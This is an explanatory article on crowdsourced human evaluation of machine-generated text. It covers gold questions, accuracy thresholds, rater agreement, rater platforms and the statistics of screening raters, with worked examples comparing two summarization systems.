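# Crowdsourced human evaluation of generated text: gold questions, trust weights and pairwise comparison

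## What crowdsourced evaluation of generated text is

Crowdsourced evaluation of generated text is a way to measure how well a computer system writes. A requester, the person or organization that sets the task and usually pays for it, shows samples of the system's output to many people online, called raters. The raters answer a short question about each sample, such as whether a summary is accurate or which of two summaries is better. The requester combines these answers, called judgments, into a score or a ranking. Researchers use the method to compare systems that summarize documents, hold conversations or answer questions at length, and companies use it to choose between versions of their models.

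### Why people do the judging

A writing task has many good answers, which makes it hard for a program to mark. The usual automatic method measures how much the system's text overlaps with a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. For summaries, the most common measure is ROUGE, which counts shared words or sequences of words. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday". The summary "Councillors voted on Tuesday to build the crossing" reports the same news but shares only three of the reference's eight words, so ROUGE on single words gives it 3/8. The false summary "The council rejected the new bridge on Tuesday" shares seven and gets 7/8.

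Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured how much evaluation results depend on the choice of reference. Using three collections in which several people had summarized each document, they scored every human summary against the others. On a version of ROUGE that runs from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged between 24.9 and 28.5, although all of them were supposed to be good. The researchers then repeatedly ranked summarization systems using different references. With one reference per document, rankings by ROUGE or by BLEU, a similar measure, correlated only very weakly to moderately across references, and some pairs of rankings correlated negatively. Rankings by measures that use a neural network to compare meaning were more stable.

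Extra references reduce this problem, but they cost money. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, found that most datasets supply just one. The reference may also be worse than the text under test. When Casola and colleagues had three master's students rate unlabeled summaries, the students often scored those from language models above those written by people. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that Goyal and colleagues saw the consequence in 2022, when readers preferred summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, but reference-based measures ranked them lower. ROUGE is still used because it is cheap and simple, and it appears in 79% of the recent summarization papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed.

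### The process, step by step

Suppose a company has two summarization systems, X and Y, and wants to know which is better. Both systems summarize the same 200 news articles, and five raters compare each pair of summaries, which makes 1,000 judgments.

The company begins by choosing articles, which should resemble those the system will be used on, since results on 200 football reports are weak evidence of how well X handles court rulings. It also needs enough articles to tell the two systems apart. If X wins 110 of the 200 pairs, its win rate is 55%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 62%, so the company cannot yet rule out that the systems are equally good.

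Next, the company writes the instructions, which must define "better". The students in *References Matter* scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance separately. A summary can easily be more fluent than another but contain a factual error, and if the company asks only which summary is better, each rater will weigh these qualities differently.

The company then recruits raters and screens them, often with gold questions, which are items whose correct answers it already knows. It collects several judgments per pair because single judgments are unreliable. If each rater picks the better summary 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right about 84% of the time.

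Five raters per pair may still not be the best use of 1,000 judgments. In *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) collected three ratings on each of 360 answers from a question-answering model and repeated this on three different days. They then simulated two ways of using a fixed number of ratings. One rating each on three times as many answers gave a noticeably steadier average than three ratings on each answer. By that reasoning, the company should find 1,000 articles and ask one rater about each. But then no two raters would judge the same pair, so the company could not see whether raters agree, or spot a bad rater by comparing them with the others. Khashabi and colleagues chose single ratings and had to rely on gold questions to find bad raters.

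Aggregation turns the judgments into a result. The simplest rule is a majority vote, where X wins a pair if four of five raters prefer it. Other rules average the judgments or give some raters' judgments more weight. Finally, the company reports the win rate, its margin of error and how well the raters agreed.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often raters give the same answer, usually with a correction for agreement by chance. Suppose that two raters, A and B, have each judged all 200 pairs:

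| | B prefers X | B prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers X | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A prefers Y | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 140 pairs, or 70%. But A chooses X 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, so even if both ignored the summaries they would both say X on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both say Y on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Chance alone gives 54%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

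κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that their own coders, who answered yes-or-no questions about research papers, reached 81% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

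With five raters, one can use an extension such as Fleiss' kappa, which starts from the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. Five raters form ten pairs. Six of them agree in a four-to-one split but only four in a three-to-two split, so a majority can suggest more agreement than there is. Agreement may be low because the raters are careless, the instructions are vague, or sensible people want different things from a summary.

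### Where the raters come from

For most of the method's history, the standard place to find raters was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where requesters posted small tasks for a fee. It opened in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 people signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), a former worker. Many workers, Kauffman included, depended on it as a full-time job, though the work typically paid poorly. Amazon's notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), gives the closing date as September 30, 2026. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, said the site had declined for years as Amazon invested little and workers left for competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Older studies such as that of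 Khashabi and colleagues drew their raters from Mechanical Turk, so nobody can now repeat them with the same pool.

CrowdFlower, founded in San Francisco in 2007, later renamed itself Figure Eight. Appen (2019), an Australian supplier of training data, announced in March of that year that it would buy the firm, then completed the purchase on April 2 and opened its own crowd to Figure Eight's customers. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report a crowd of more than a million contractors, and most of Appen's revenue now comes from its China business.

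Prolific is among the competitors that outlived Mechanical Turk. It has over 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries, according to Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), and it sells to AI laboratories as well as academics. The company checks identity documents and looks for automated answers. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company promises requesters double their money back for any submission that its bot checks flag.

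Public arenas don't recruit raters. On LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, visitors put questions to two unnamed language models, saw the answers side by side and voted for the better one. Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by the end of June. That scale is far beyond what a requester could buy. But visitors choose the questions, so a company that wants 200 particular articles judged still has to find raters elsewhere.

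### What goes wrong

Some raters answer without reading. Khashabi and colleagues found and removed only 5 such raters out of 88 in an evaluation of translation systems. But in their earlier experiments, such raters had completed up to half of all the tasks, and some had answered correctly at first and switched to arbitrary answers later. Random answers pull every result toward a tie. If attentive raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time and half of the judgments come from people clicking at random, X's share drops to 55%.

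Attentive raters also differ in skill. One may check each summary against the article and notice a wrong date, while another judges by how smoothly the text reads. A majority vote counts them equally, so three raters who miss the date outvote two who catch it. Trust weights are meant to correct this by assigning each rater a number that sets how much their judgment counts.

The way the page presents the question can also bias the answers. Position bias is a tendency to favor a text because of where or when it appears, rather than its quality. Suppose that X and Y are equally good, that X always appears on the left, and that one judgment in ten goes to the left-hand text regardless. X then gets that tenth plus half of the rest, which again comes to 55%. The company could not tell from the total alone whether careless raters had shrunk a real advantage or the layout had created a false one.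 Hiring more raters from the same pool would not help, because both errors would recur in the same proportion. The company can instead show each pair in both orders to balance out position bias, and use gold questions to identify careless raters.

### What researchers report doing

Published research shows little sign of such precautions. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that studied longer generated texts and used human evaluation. The team then read a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 284 that actually met these criteria.

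No single form of rating dominates in those 284 papers. Yes-or-no judgments appear in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales, which ask for a degree of agreement or quality, in 22% each, and numeric scores in 21%. Most of the studies are small. Among papers that give the figures, the median is three raters and 170 items, and no paper calculated in advance how many items it needed. Only 6% describe any step to filter out bad data, such as attention checks, and 22% describe any procedure for ensuring quality, including rater training and pilot studies. Fewer than half report agreement between raters, and 65% do not say where they recruited raters.

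These figures cover only what papers reported, and some teams will have screened their raters without writing it down. Not all the raters were strangers from a marketplace, either. Of the papers that describe their raters, half used people they called experts and 13% used the papers' own authors, for whom trick questions would make less sense. On the other hand, the coders gave credit for any mention of a procedure, however little detail it gave. Readers of a claim that people preferred X to Y usually can't check whether careless raters or a fixed page layout contributed to the result.

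### How LLM judges have changed the job

Many researchers now replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that takes the instructions and the texts and returns a verdict. This is fast and cheap. According to Becker and colleagues, LLM judges can agree closely with human preferences, but they have their own biases, including a tendency to rate longer answers higher and to change their verdicts depending on the order of the texts.

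About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read use LLM judges. In their wider count of papers on longer generated texts, about 61% included human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation rose from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers on longer texts grew faster. These counts are rough, since language models sorted the papers and the coders threw out a fifth of the sample they checked.

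Researchers now also use human ratings as the standard for testing an LLM judge. The company might have a model compare all 200 pairs, pay people to rate 50 of them, and trust the model on the rest if its judgments mostly match theirs. Mei and colleagues describe this practice as growing, but they found that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large conference, that had people and models rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

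Errors in human ratings have a different effect when the ratings are used to test a judge, because they distort the judge's measured accuracy. If the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, a flawless judge will appear to be right only 84% of the time. A judge that shares the raters' preference for the left-hand text will appear more accurate than it is. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in how papers document human ratings used for this purpose.

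## How gold questions are written, hidden and graded

In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues described how CrowdFlower used gold questions to screen its raters. Appen, which now owns CrowdFlower's business, still runs a similar system.

### From the entry quiz to removal

Suppose the company comparing X and Y runs its task on Appen, and a rater named Dana opens it. She starts with a quiz of only gold questions and must reach the company's accuracy threshold before she sees any paid work. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, a rater who fails the quiz gets no pay and can never enter that job again.

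If Dana passes, the paid work is split into pages. Appen's *Quality Management* describes an older interface in which each page holds five to ten items, including one gold question that isn't marked as such. In the current interface, the company chooses how many gold questions a page contains and how often they appear. The checks continue after the quiz because some raters start carefully and then stop trying, as Khashabi and colleagues saw.

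CrowdFlower's formula for a rater's score is simple:

accuracy = 1 − missed / shown

If Dana has seen 12 gold questions and missed 3, her accuracy is 1 − 3/12 = 75%. A threshold of 80% would exclude her.

A rater who misses a gold question may have a valid objection. The platform normally shows her the company's answer and the reason for it, and she can contest the question as unfair or wrong. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, the company can see what share of raters missed or contested each question and read their explanations. It can then change the answer, disable the question or mark it as valid.

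Suppose one of Dana's three misses was the company's mistake. If the company corrects the answer key so that her answer counts as right, her accuracy rises to 1 − 2/12, or 83%. If it disables the question, which removes it from both counts, her accuracy rises to 1 − 2/11, or 82%. Either change puts her above the threshold, and the platform lets her resume work. When too many raters miss or contest the questions in a job, Appen pauses the whole job and emails the requester.

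If Dana stays below the threshold, the platform leaves all her judgments out of the final results, including the careful ones. It replaces them with judgments from raters who have stayed above the threshold. Without replacements, the pairs she judged would have four votes instead of five, and some would end in a two-two tie.

### Whether to show raters their mistakes

The company can also hide the answers, so Dana never learns which items were gold. This makes it harder for raters to share the answers, but Dana no longer gets the explanation and can't contest a faulty question she doesn't know about.

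Gold questions that reveal their answers afterwards are called visible gold. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback at Amazon. They asked raters on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The score for a face was the area shared by the rater's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. A missed face scored zero.

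The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold questions and 75.5 when about one photograph in five was a visible gold question. Putting all the visible gold questions at the start gave the same 75.5 average, but quality declined as raters went on. Quality held steady when gold questions continued throughout the job, which supports testing raters from start to finish.

The researchers tried paying raters per face, offering bonuses afterwards, splitting crowded photographs into smaller jobs and having raters build on each other's boxes, but none of these did better than the baseline.

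A more elaborate version of visible gold reached 79.3. It tested raters often at first and less often later, showed them their running accuracy in a banner, and paid bonuses for good work. A rater who failed one gold question immediately got another, and three failures in a row could get the rater blocked. The researchers made all these changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They compared bonuses with warnings separately, in the simpler design, and found no significant difference.

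It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning. In the simpler conditions, Hettiachchi and colleagues blocked nobody and threw out almost no work, so deleting bad answers can't explain the rise from 73.7 to 75.5. But many raters left after a few tasks when gold was visible, and the researchers believe the checks drove some of them away. If those raters were the careless ones, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything.

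Which of two summaries is better can be a matter of taste, unlike the position of a face in a photograph. There is some evidence that training helps with text tasks too. The Amazon team cites work by Gadiraju and colleagues in which training improved performance by 5% across four kinds of task, including judging the sentiment of a text. They also cite a finding that the examples chosen for training can bias raters. If every explanation in the X and Y task praises brevity, raters will learn to pick the shorter summary. They will then agree more often, but only because the company has taught them its own preference.

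### What makes a good gold question

A gold question needs an answer that a careful person could not reasonably reject. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends accepting more than one answer where opinions may differ a little. For example, if a message is clearly positive but people could disagree about how positive, both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" should count as correct. Similarly, on a graded pairwise scale, both "A slightly better" and "A much better" can count as correct. When the only choices are A and B, accepting both would let everyone pass, so a pair on which reasonable people disagree cannot be used as a gold question.

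A gold question must also look like the rest of the work. Appen's current system partly enforces this by making requesters convert existing items into gold questions rather than upload separate ones. But raters will still soon notice if the gold pairs contain summaries of 20 words in a task where the rest run to 60.

The company should spread the correct answers evenly over the options. If the better summary is on the left in eight of ten gold pairs, a rater who always clicks left will score 80% without reading the summaries. With five on each side, the same rater scores 50%. The company should also balance the gold pairs by system, length and style. If system X wrote the better summary in nearly all of them and its style is recognizable, raters will learn from the feedback to favor X.

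On Appen's platform, one wrong part makes a whole multi-part gold question wrong. If a rater answers each of four parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get all four right only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, so a good rater could fail. The requester can avoid this by supplying answers for only some of the parts, since the platform ignores the others when grading.

The explanation should refer to the instructions and show the rater why the other answer is wrong. Writing it also tests the question. If the company can't explain its answer without adding a rule that isn't in the instructions, the fault is in the question or the instructions.

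### Planting errors by program

Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and a long job needs many of them because each rater sees a given question only once. Oleson and colleagues instead generated them with a program, a method called programmatic gold. The program takes items known to be correct and plants a known error in each, so the requester knows the right answer.

The company could take 20 summaries that its staff have checked against the articles and make five altered versions of each, for example by changing a date, a number or a name, or by reversing the outcome of a vote. That gives up to 100 gold questions. No rater should see two versions of the same summary, since the differences would reveal the planted errors. The company can also plant the kinds of errors that raters tend to overlook.

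Oleson and colleagues report accuracy of 88% without gold questions and 99% with them. Hettiachchi and colleagues, summarizing that work, add that the program allowed more gold per ordinary question without raising costs. Researchers can calculate this kind of accuracy only when they know the right answers, so the gain of 11 percentage points does not show how much gold questions would improve a comparison based on preference.

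Oleson and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as raters learned to recognize the gold questions. A rater who recognizes them can answer those carefully and guess the rest. Suppose someone recognizes eight gold pairs out of ten, answers them correctly, and picks at random everywhere else. Their expected score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% on the gold pairs but only 50% on the ordinary ones. A program that always changes numbers causes a milder form of this problem, since raters will learn to check the numbers and skim the rest.

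The planted error must also be a real one. Changing "Tuesday" to "this week" leaves a summary true, and a program that swaps words at random will sometimes create no error. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had the reverse problem, because it needed error marks that were false. It gave raters a translation with errors already marked, and added false marks to see whether the raters would trust them too much. To be more confident that the added marks were wrong, the researchers placed them only on words where none of three earlier raters had found an error, and labeled each one as a major error. They hid these marks among those of the rater who had marked the most errors, so that they would stand out less.

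If workers judge whether a single summary is accurate, gold questions made by planting errors all have the same answer. A worker who calls every summary inaccurate would get a perfect score on them, so the gold set also needs accurate summaries.

### Gold for text without an answer key

There is no answer key for which of two summaries is better. To write a gold question, the requester therefore has to create a difference in quality between them, ask about something else that has a known answer, or find pairs on which qualified people agree.

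The easiest way to create a difference in quality between two summaries is to damage one of them. The company can delete half a sentence or shuffle the words, then ask raters to compare the result with the original. This catches raters who click at random, but anyone who glances at the two texts will pass, even without opening the article.

A planted factual error demands more of the rater. If both summaries read well but one dates a vote to Tuesday and the other to Thursday, the rater has to check the article. This kind of test is hard to hide. Ordinary pairs come from two different systems and share little wording, so two summaries that differ by only one word are obviously gold. Putting the error in a summary with different wording is safer, as long as the two are otherwise about equally good.

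A comprehension question asks about the article, for instance how many councillors voted in favor. It has a clear answer and shows whether the rater has read the relevant passage. But raters will easily recognize it as a test unless every item includes one. A rater can also understand the article and still choose carelessly between the summaries.

The company could also use pairs on which experts agree. This is closest to the real task, but experts can agree by chance. If two summaries are equally good and three experts choose independently at random, they will all pick the same one 25% of the time. With five experts, this falls to about 6%. Asking the experts to write down their reasons before they see each other's choices would help remove these pairs.

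### The check in machine translation

Machine translation research has the longest record of checking raters with damaged text. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, wanted a test that did not depend on experts, because experts agreed so poorly. At WMT, the annual translation evaluation, agreement between raters from 2011 to 2014 had kappas of only 0.26 to 0.40, so grading people against their verdicts would have penalized many reasonable raters.

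One method checked each rater's scores against their other scores. Raters on Mechanical Turk scored 100 translations one at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. In each set, 70 were unaltered outputs from translation systems, 10 were damaged copies of some of these outputs, 10 were exact repeats of others, and 10 were translations by people. At least 40 other items separated a copy from its original, and raters could not go back to earlier items.

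For the question of whether a translation kept the meaning, a program deleted a run of words. Early trials had shown that the damage had to grow with the length of the text:

| Words in the translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | One fifth, rounded down |

For the question of whether the text was fluent, the program copied two words into another part of the sentence.

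A careful rater might give a translation 72 and its damaged copy 45, a drop of 27 points, but differ by only 4 points when scoring the same text twice. For someone moving the slider at random, the two gaps would be about the same size on average. The researchers compared each rater's two sets of gaps using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, and kept the rater's work only if the damaged copies produced significantly larger gaps than the repeats, at the 5% level.

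When raters judged meaning in translations from Spanish into English, only 192 of 543 completed sets (35%) came from raters who passed, compared with 73% for translations from English into Spanish. Graham and colleagues did not withhold payment for failure alone, since an honest rater might lack the reading skill to pass. They paid for 410 of the 543 sets and discarded more than half of those.

They also chose not to use an entry quiz, arguing that an anonymous rater could have someone else take it, or pass it honestly and then rush through the paid work.

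Versions of these checks remain in use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the software behind WMT's 2026 evaluation. The software lets a researcher require that a translation receive a certain score, that the rater mark an error in a certain place, or that a translation score higher than a deliberately bad one. In a tutorial, a rater who fails a check gets a warning and can't continue until they pass. During the real work, the software records a pass or failure without telling the rater. At the end, it issues a code that a crowdsourcing site can use to accept or reject the work.

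This separates teaching from testing, whereas visible gold uses the same question for both. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the data released that year also have separate pools of tutorial items and attention checks, alongside 102,060 ordinary items. The release covers 383 raters in all.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) explains how to make a tutorial with known answers for many languages. The raters were to judge translations from English into Japanese, but the six-step tutorial showed translations into English so that the designers could be sure which errors the English text contained and how serious each was. In a small trial with professional translators, the tutorial, clearer instructions and a marked scale together reduced the average gap between two raters' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4. The trial did not test the tutorial alone.

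### Two gold pairs for X and Y

Suppose one of the company's 200 articles reads: "The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to build a second bridge. Work will begin in March and cost €12 million. Residents of Mill Street told the meeting that they feared more traffic."

The company writes this gold pair, and gives A as the correct answer:

- **A:** "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to build a second bridge. The €12 million project starts in March."
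- **B:** "Plans for a second bridge failed on Tuesday, when councillors rejected the €12 million project by 7 votes to 4."

This pair is a good gold question because both summaries are fluent and about the same length, and a rater who reads only the summaries can't tell which is right. The error concerns the main event, so it outweighs any small difference in style. The explanation is easy to write: the council voted to build the bridge, and B reports the opposite.

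The company then writes another pair for the same article, again with A as the correct answer:

- **A:** "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to build a second bridge for €12 million."
- **B:** "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to build a second bridge for €12 million. Work starts in March. Mill Street residents fear more traffic."

The stated reason is that a summary should be concise. But B is also accurate and short, and it includes an objection many readers would want to know about. A rater who chooses B has done nothing wrong unless the instructions put brevity first.

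A few questions like this can change the result of the whole comparison. Suppose X writes shorter summaries than Y, and 60% of attentive raters prefer the shorter ones while 40% prefer the fuller ones. X should get 60% of the votes. If the faulty gold questions remove half of the raters who prefer fuller summaries, 60 raters who favor X remain for every 20 who favor Y. Replacements must pass the same test, so their preferences split in the same proportion, and X's share rises to 75%.

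The company would not detect the problem from agreement between raters, the usual measure of quality. Two raters chosen at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time before the removals and 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, afterwards. The company would see agreement improve and might conclude that the gold questions were working.

The rate of contested answers offers some protection if raters can see the key and are willing to complain. An easier precaution is to give the draft questions to several colleagues who have not seen the key. If one of them reads the article carefully and still picks the other summary, the company should drop the pair or rewrite it.

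### Whether gold tests attention or judgment

Even if the gold questions are sound, a rater could pass them all and still be a poor judge, because noticing that four words are missing from a sentence is much easier than choosing between two good translations.

A study on Mechanical Turk lends this some support. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used repeats and damaged translations to screen raters of German-to-English translation. Of the 225 people in the text version, 42 passed, or about 19%. Their combined scores ranked a professional human translation below all the machine systems. In a version where raters listened to the translations, about 20% passed, and the human translation again came last.

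The question raters were asked is partly to blame. They judged how well each translation matched the meaning of a reference translation, without seeing the German, so the human translation may have lost points for its freer wording. The damaged copies could not reveal this problem. Replacing random words also makes a translation less like the reference, so a rater who simply rewarded similarity to the reference would pass the check and still mark down the human translation.

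Other comparisons suggest that crowds miss fine differences. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites earlier evidence that crowd workers tolerate subtle errors more than professional translators do. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared WMT's crowd ratings with those of professionals who marked and classified each error. The two sets of ratings correlated weakly and ranked the systems quite differently. The professionals' ratings showed a large gap between human and machine translation when they marked errors in detail, but not when they used simpler methods, so the rating method mattered as well as the raters' skill.

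However, the crowd that Graham and colleagues screened produced rankings similar to WMT's original 2012 results. Attentive raters may have been enough then because the systems made more obvious mistakes. Comparing two strong systems is harder, and gold questions made by crudely damaging text are a poor test of whether a rater can do it.

The objection is weaker for planted factual errors. Checking a summary against its article is part of the real task, so a rater who catches a plausible wrong date has shown some of the skill the company needs. The company can make the test more relevant by planting errors similar to those X and Y actually make. Gold questions can't test taste this way, because preferring the fuller of two accurate summaries is not an error.

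## Setting the accuracy threshold and the number of gold questions

One answer to a gold question is weak evidence about a rater, since someone who clicks at random gets half of two-option questions right on average. The requester has to decide how many gold questions to ask and how many right answers to require.

### False passes and false rejections

An accuracy threshold works like a statistical test, and it can fail in two ways. It can admit a rater who is guessing (a false pass) or shut out a competent one (a false rejection). Suppose a rater gets each gold question right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly s right answers out of g is

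P(s) = g! / (s! (g − s)!) × pˢ × (1 − p)ᵍ⁻ˢ

and the chance of passing is the sum of P(s) from the pass mark up to g.

If a test has 10 two-option gold questions and a pass mark of 7, a rater who guesses passes 17% of the time, because 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers contain at least seven right. A rater with an 80% chance of getting each question right fails 12% of the time.

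| Gold questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 32% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 4% |

Raising the pass mark lets fewer careless raters through but rejects more careful ones. Asking more gold questions reduces both errors, but each question takes time the rater could have used for real work.

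Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how many applicants guess. Suppose that half of the applicants to the X and Y task guess, the rest are right on 80% of gold questions, and attentive raters prefer X 60% of the time. After a 10-question quiz with a pass mark of 7, guessers make up 16% of the admitted raters and X's share is 58.4%. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, guessers make up 6% and X's share is 59.4%. That one-point difference is much smaller than the 7-point margin of error from judging only 200 pairs. But if nine in ten applicants guess, X's share is about 54% with the shorter quiz and 56% with the longer one, and the company needs a much harder test.

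The right threshold also depends on the number of answer options. *CounterCount* (2026) describes a quiz for raters who were to count features in doctored pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged cat, by choosing among four numbers. The pass mark was 87.5%, or seven out of eight, because the researchers estimated that requiring a perfect score would wrongly reject about a fifth of excellent raters. That estimate is consistent with raters being right 97% of the time, since they would then make exactly one mistake in eight questions about 19% of the time. Allowing one mistake still kept out nearly all guessers, because someone guessing among four options gets seven or more right only about once in 2,600 attempts, compared with once in 28 if there are two options.

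A high failure rate does not prove that a test is catching bad raters. *SafeTutors* (2026) recruited 33 people on Prolific to confirm or reject labels describing how an AI tutor's reply could harm a student. To qualify, they had to get at least eight of ten test items right, and nine people (27%) failed. The table above gives a 32% failure rate at that pass mark for raters who each have an 80% chance of getting an item right. So we would expect about this many people to fail by chance even if all 33 were equally competent at that level.

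### The 70% convention

A common threshold is 70%. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), for example, required raters on CrowdFlower to get at least 70% of the test questions right before they could compare pairs of rules. It also removed anyone who finished a page in under three minutes.

A 70% threshold makes some sense when each question has two options. A score of about 66% is as likely to come from a guesser as from a rater who is right 80% of the time, so 70% leans slightly toward keeping guessers out. That balance point rises to 78% if careful raters get 95% right on two-option questions, and falls to 53% if they get 80% right on questions with four options. A requester can find out what careful raters score by first giving the questions to a few of them.

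Few requesters seem to do this. In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) looked at three research teams that had used crowds to label relationships between things named in a text. The teams set thresholds of 67%, 80% and 85%, and made 13%, 20% and 30% of their questions gold. None described how they chose these numbers. CrowdFlower's defaults at the time were an 80% threshold and 20% gold questions.

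A percentage threshold also means little without the number of questions. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) mentions a study that required at least 70% on three screening questions. Two out of three is only 67%, so a rater had to answer all three correctly. If each question had two options, a rater who guessed would pass 12.5% of the time, and a rater who is right 80% of the time would fail 49% of the time.

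The share of gold questions also varies between projects. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment during an uprising in Bangladesh, used gold for 2% of the comments that raters labeled, while *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) used it for 10% of the image searches. A rater who does 100 items would see 10 gold questions at the higher rate but only 2 at the lower one, which is too few to judge the rater.

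### Checking after every question

The table of errors applies when the requester checks a rater's score once, at the end, but platforms often check it after every gold question. Appen, for example, removes a rater whose accuracy falls below the minimum "at any time".

Each extra check increases the chance that a competent rater will be permanently removed after a run of mistakes. Early checks are the riskiest because accuracy varies widely when it is based on only a few questions. A rater who misses the first question has an accuracy of 0%, and one who misses only the third has 67% at that point. A 70% threshold would remove both, even if they would have gone on to get 19 out of 20 right.

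Over 20 two-option questions with a 70% threshold, the timing of the checks makes this difference:

| When the requester checks | Guesser survives | 80% rater removed |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after question 20 | 6% | 9% |
| After every question from the 10th | 2% | 29% |
| After every question from the 1st | 0.8% | 60% |

Requiring a minimum number of gold answers before the first check therefore halves the number of wrongful removals but lets in a few more guessers. On Appen, an entry quiz provides this minimum. A ten-question quiz followed by one gold question per page corresponds to the middle row if the quiz answers count toward the running score. A 29% removal rate is still high, so a requester who wants continuous checks should set a lower threshold after the quiz than for the quiz itself.

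A more careful rule takes the uncertainty of the score into account. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, compare a rater who got 1 of 3 tasks wrong with one who got 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an observed accuracy of 67%, but only the second has clearly shown a problem. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true accuracy:

[â + z²/2g ± z √(â(1 − â)/g + z²/4g²)] / (1 + z²/g)

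Here â is the observed accuracy, g is the number of gold questions, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. The interval runs from 25% to 92% for the rater with 3 answers and from 52% to 79% for the rater with 30. If the threshold is 80%, the company would remove the second rater, whose whole interval is below the threshold, and keep testing the first.

Joglekar and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation where raters made errors 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. They estimated the error rates from disagreements between raters instead of gold questions, but the removal rule is the same. They set a penalty for each poor rater kept and a larger one for each good rater removed. At their best thresholds, the cautious rule and the ordinary one did about equally well. The cautious rule did much better when the threshold was badly chosen, which is an advantage given how most requesters choose it. However,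 the penalties were arbitrary, and when the penalty for removing good raters was high enough, the best policy was to remove nobody.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed-length quiz wastes questions on people whose ability is already obvious. Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies it to choosing which rater to ask about an item and when to stop asking, but the method also suits an entry quiz.

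The company starts with even odds that a rater is competent (right 80% of the time) rather than guessing (right 50% of the time). Each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The company passes the rater when the odds reach 18 to 1 and fails them when the odds drop to about 1 to 10. A rater who starts with seven right answers in a row passes, and one who starts with three wrong answers in a row fails. A competent rater needs about 14 questions on average and a guesser about 11. Both error rates are slightly lower than those of the fixed 20-question test. Checking after every answer doesn't raise them because the limits already allow for repeated checks.

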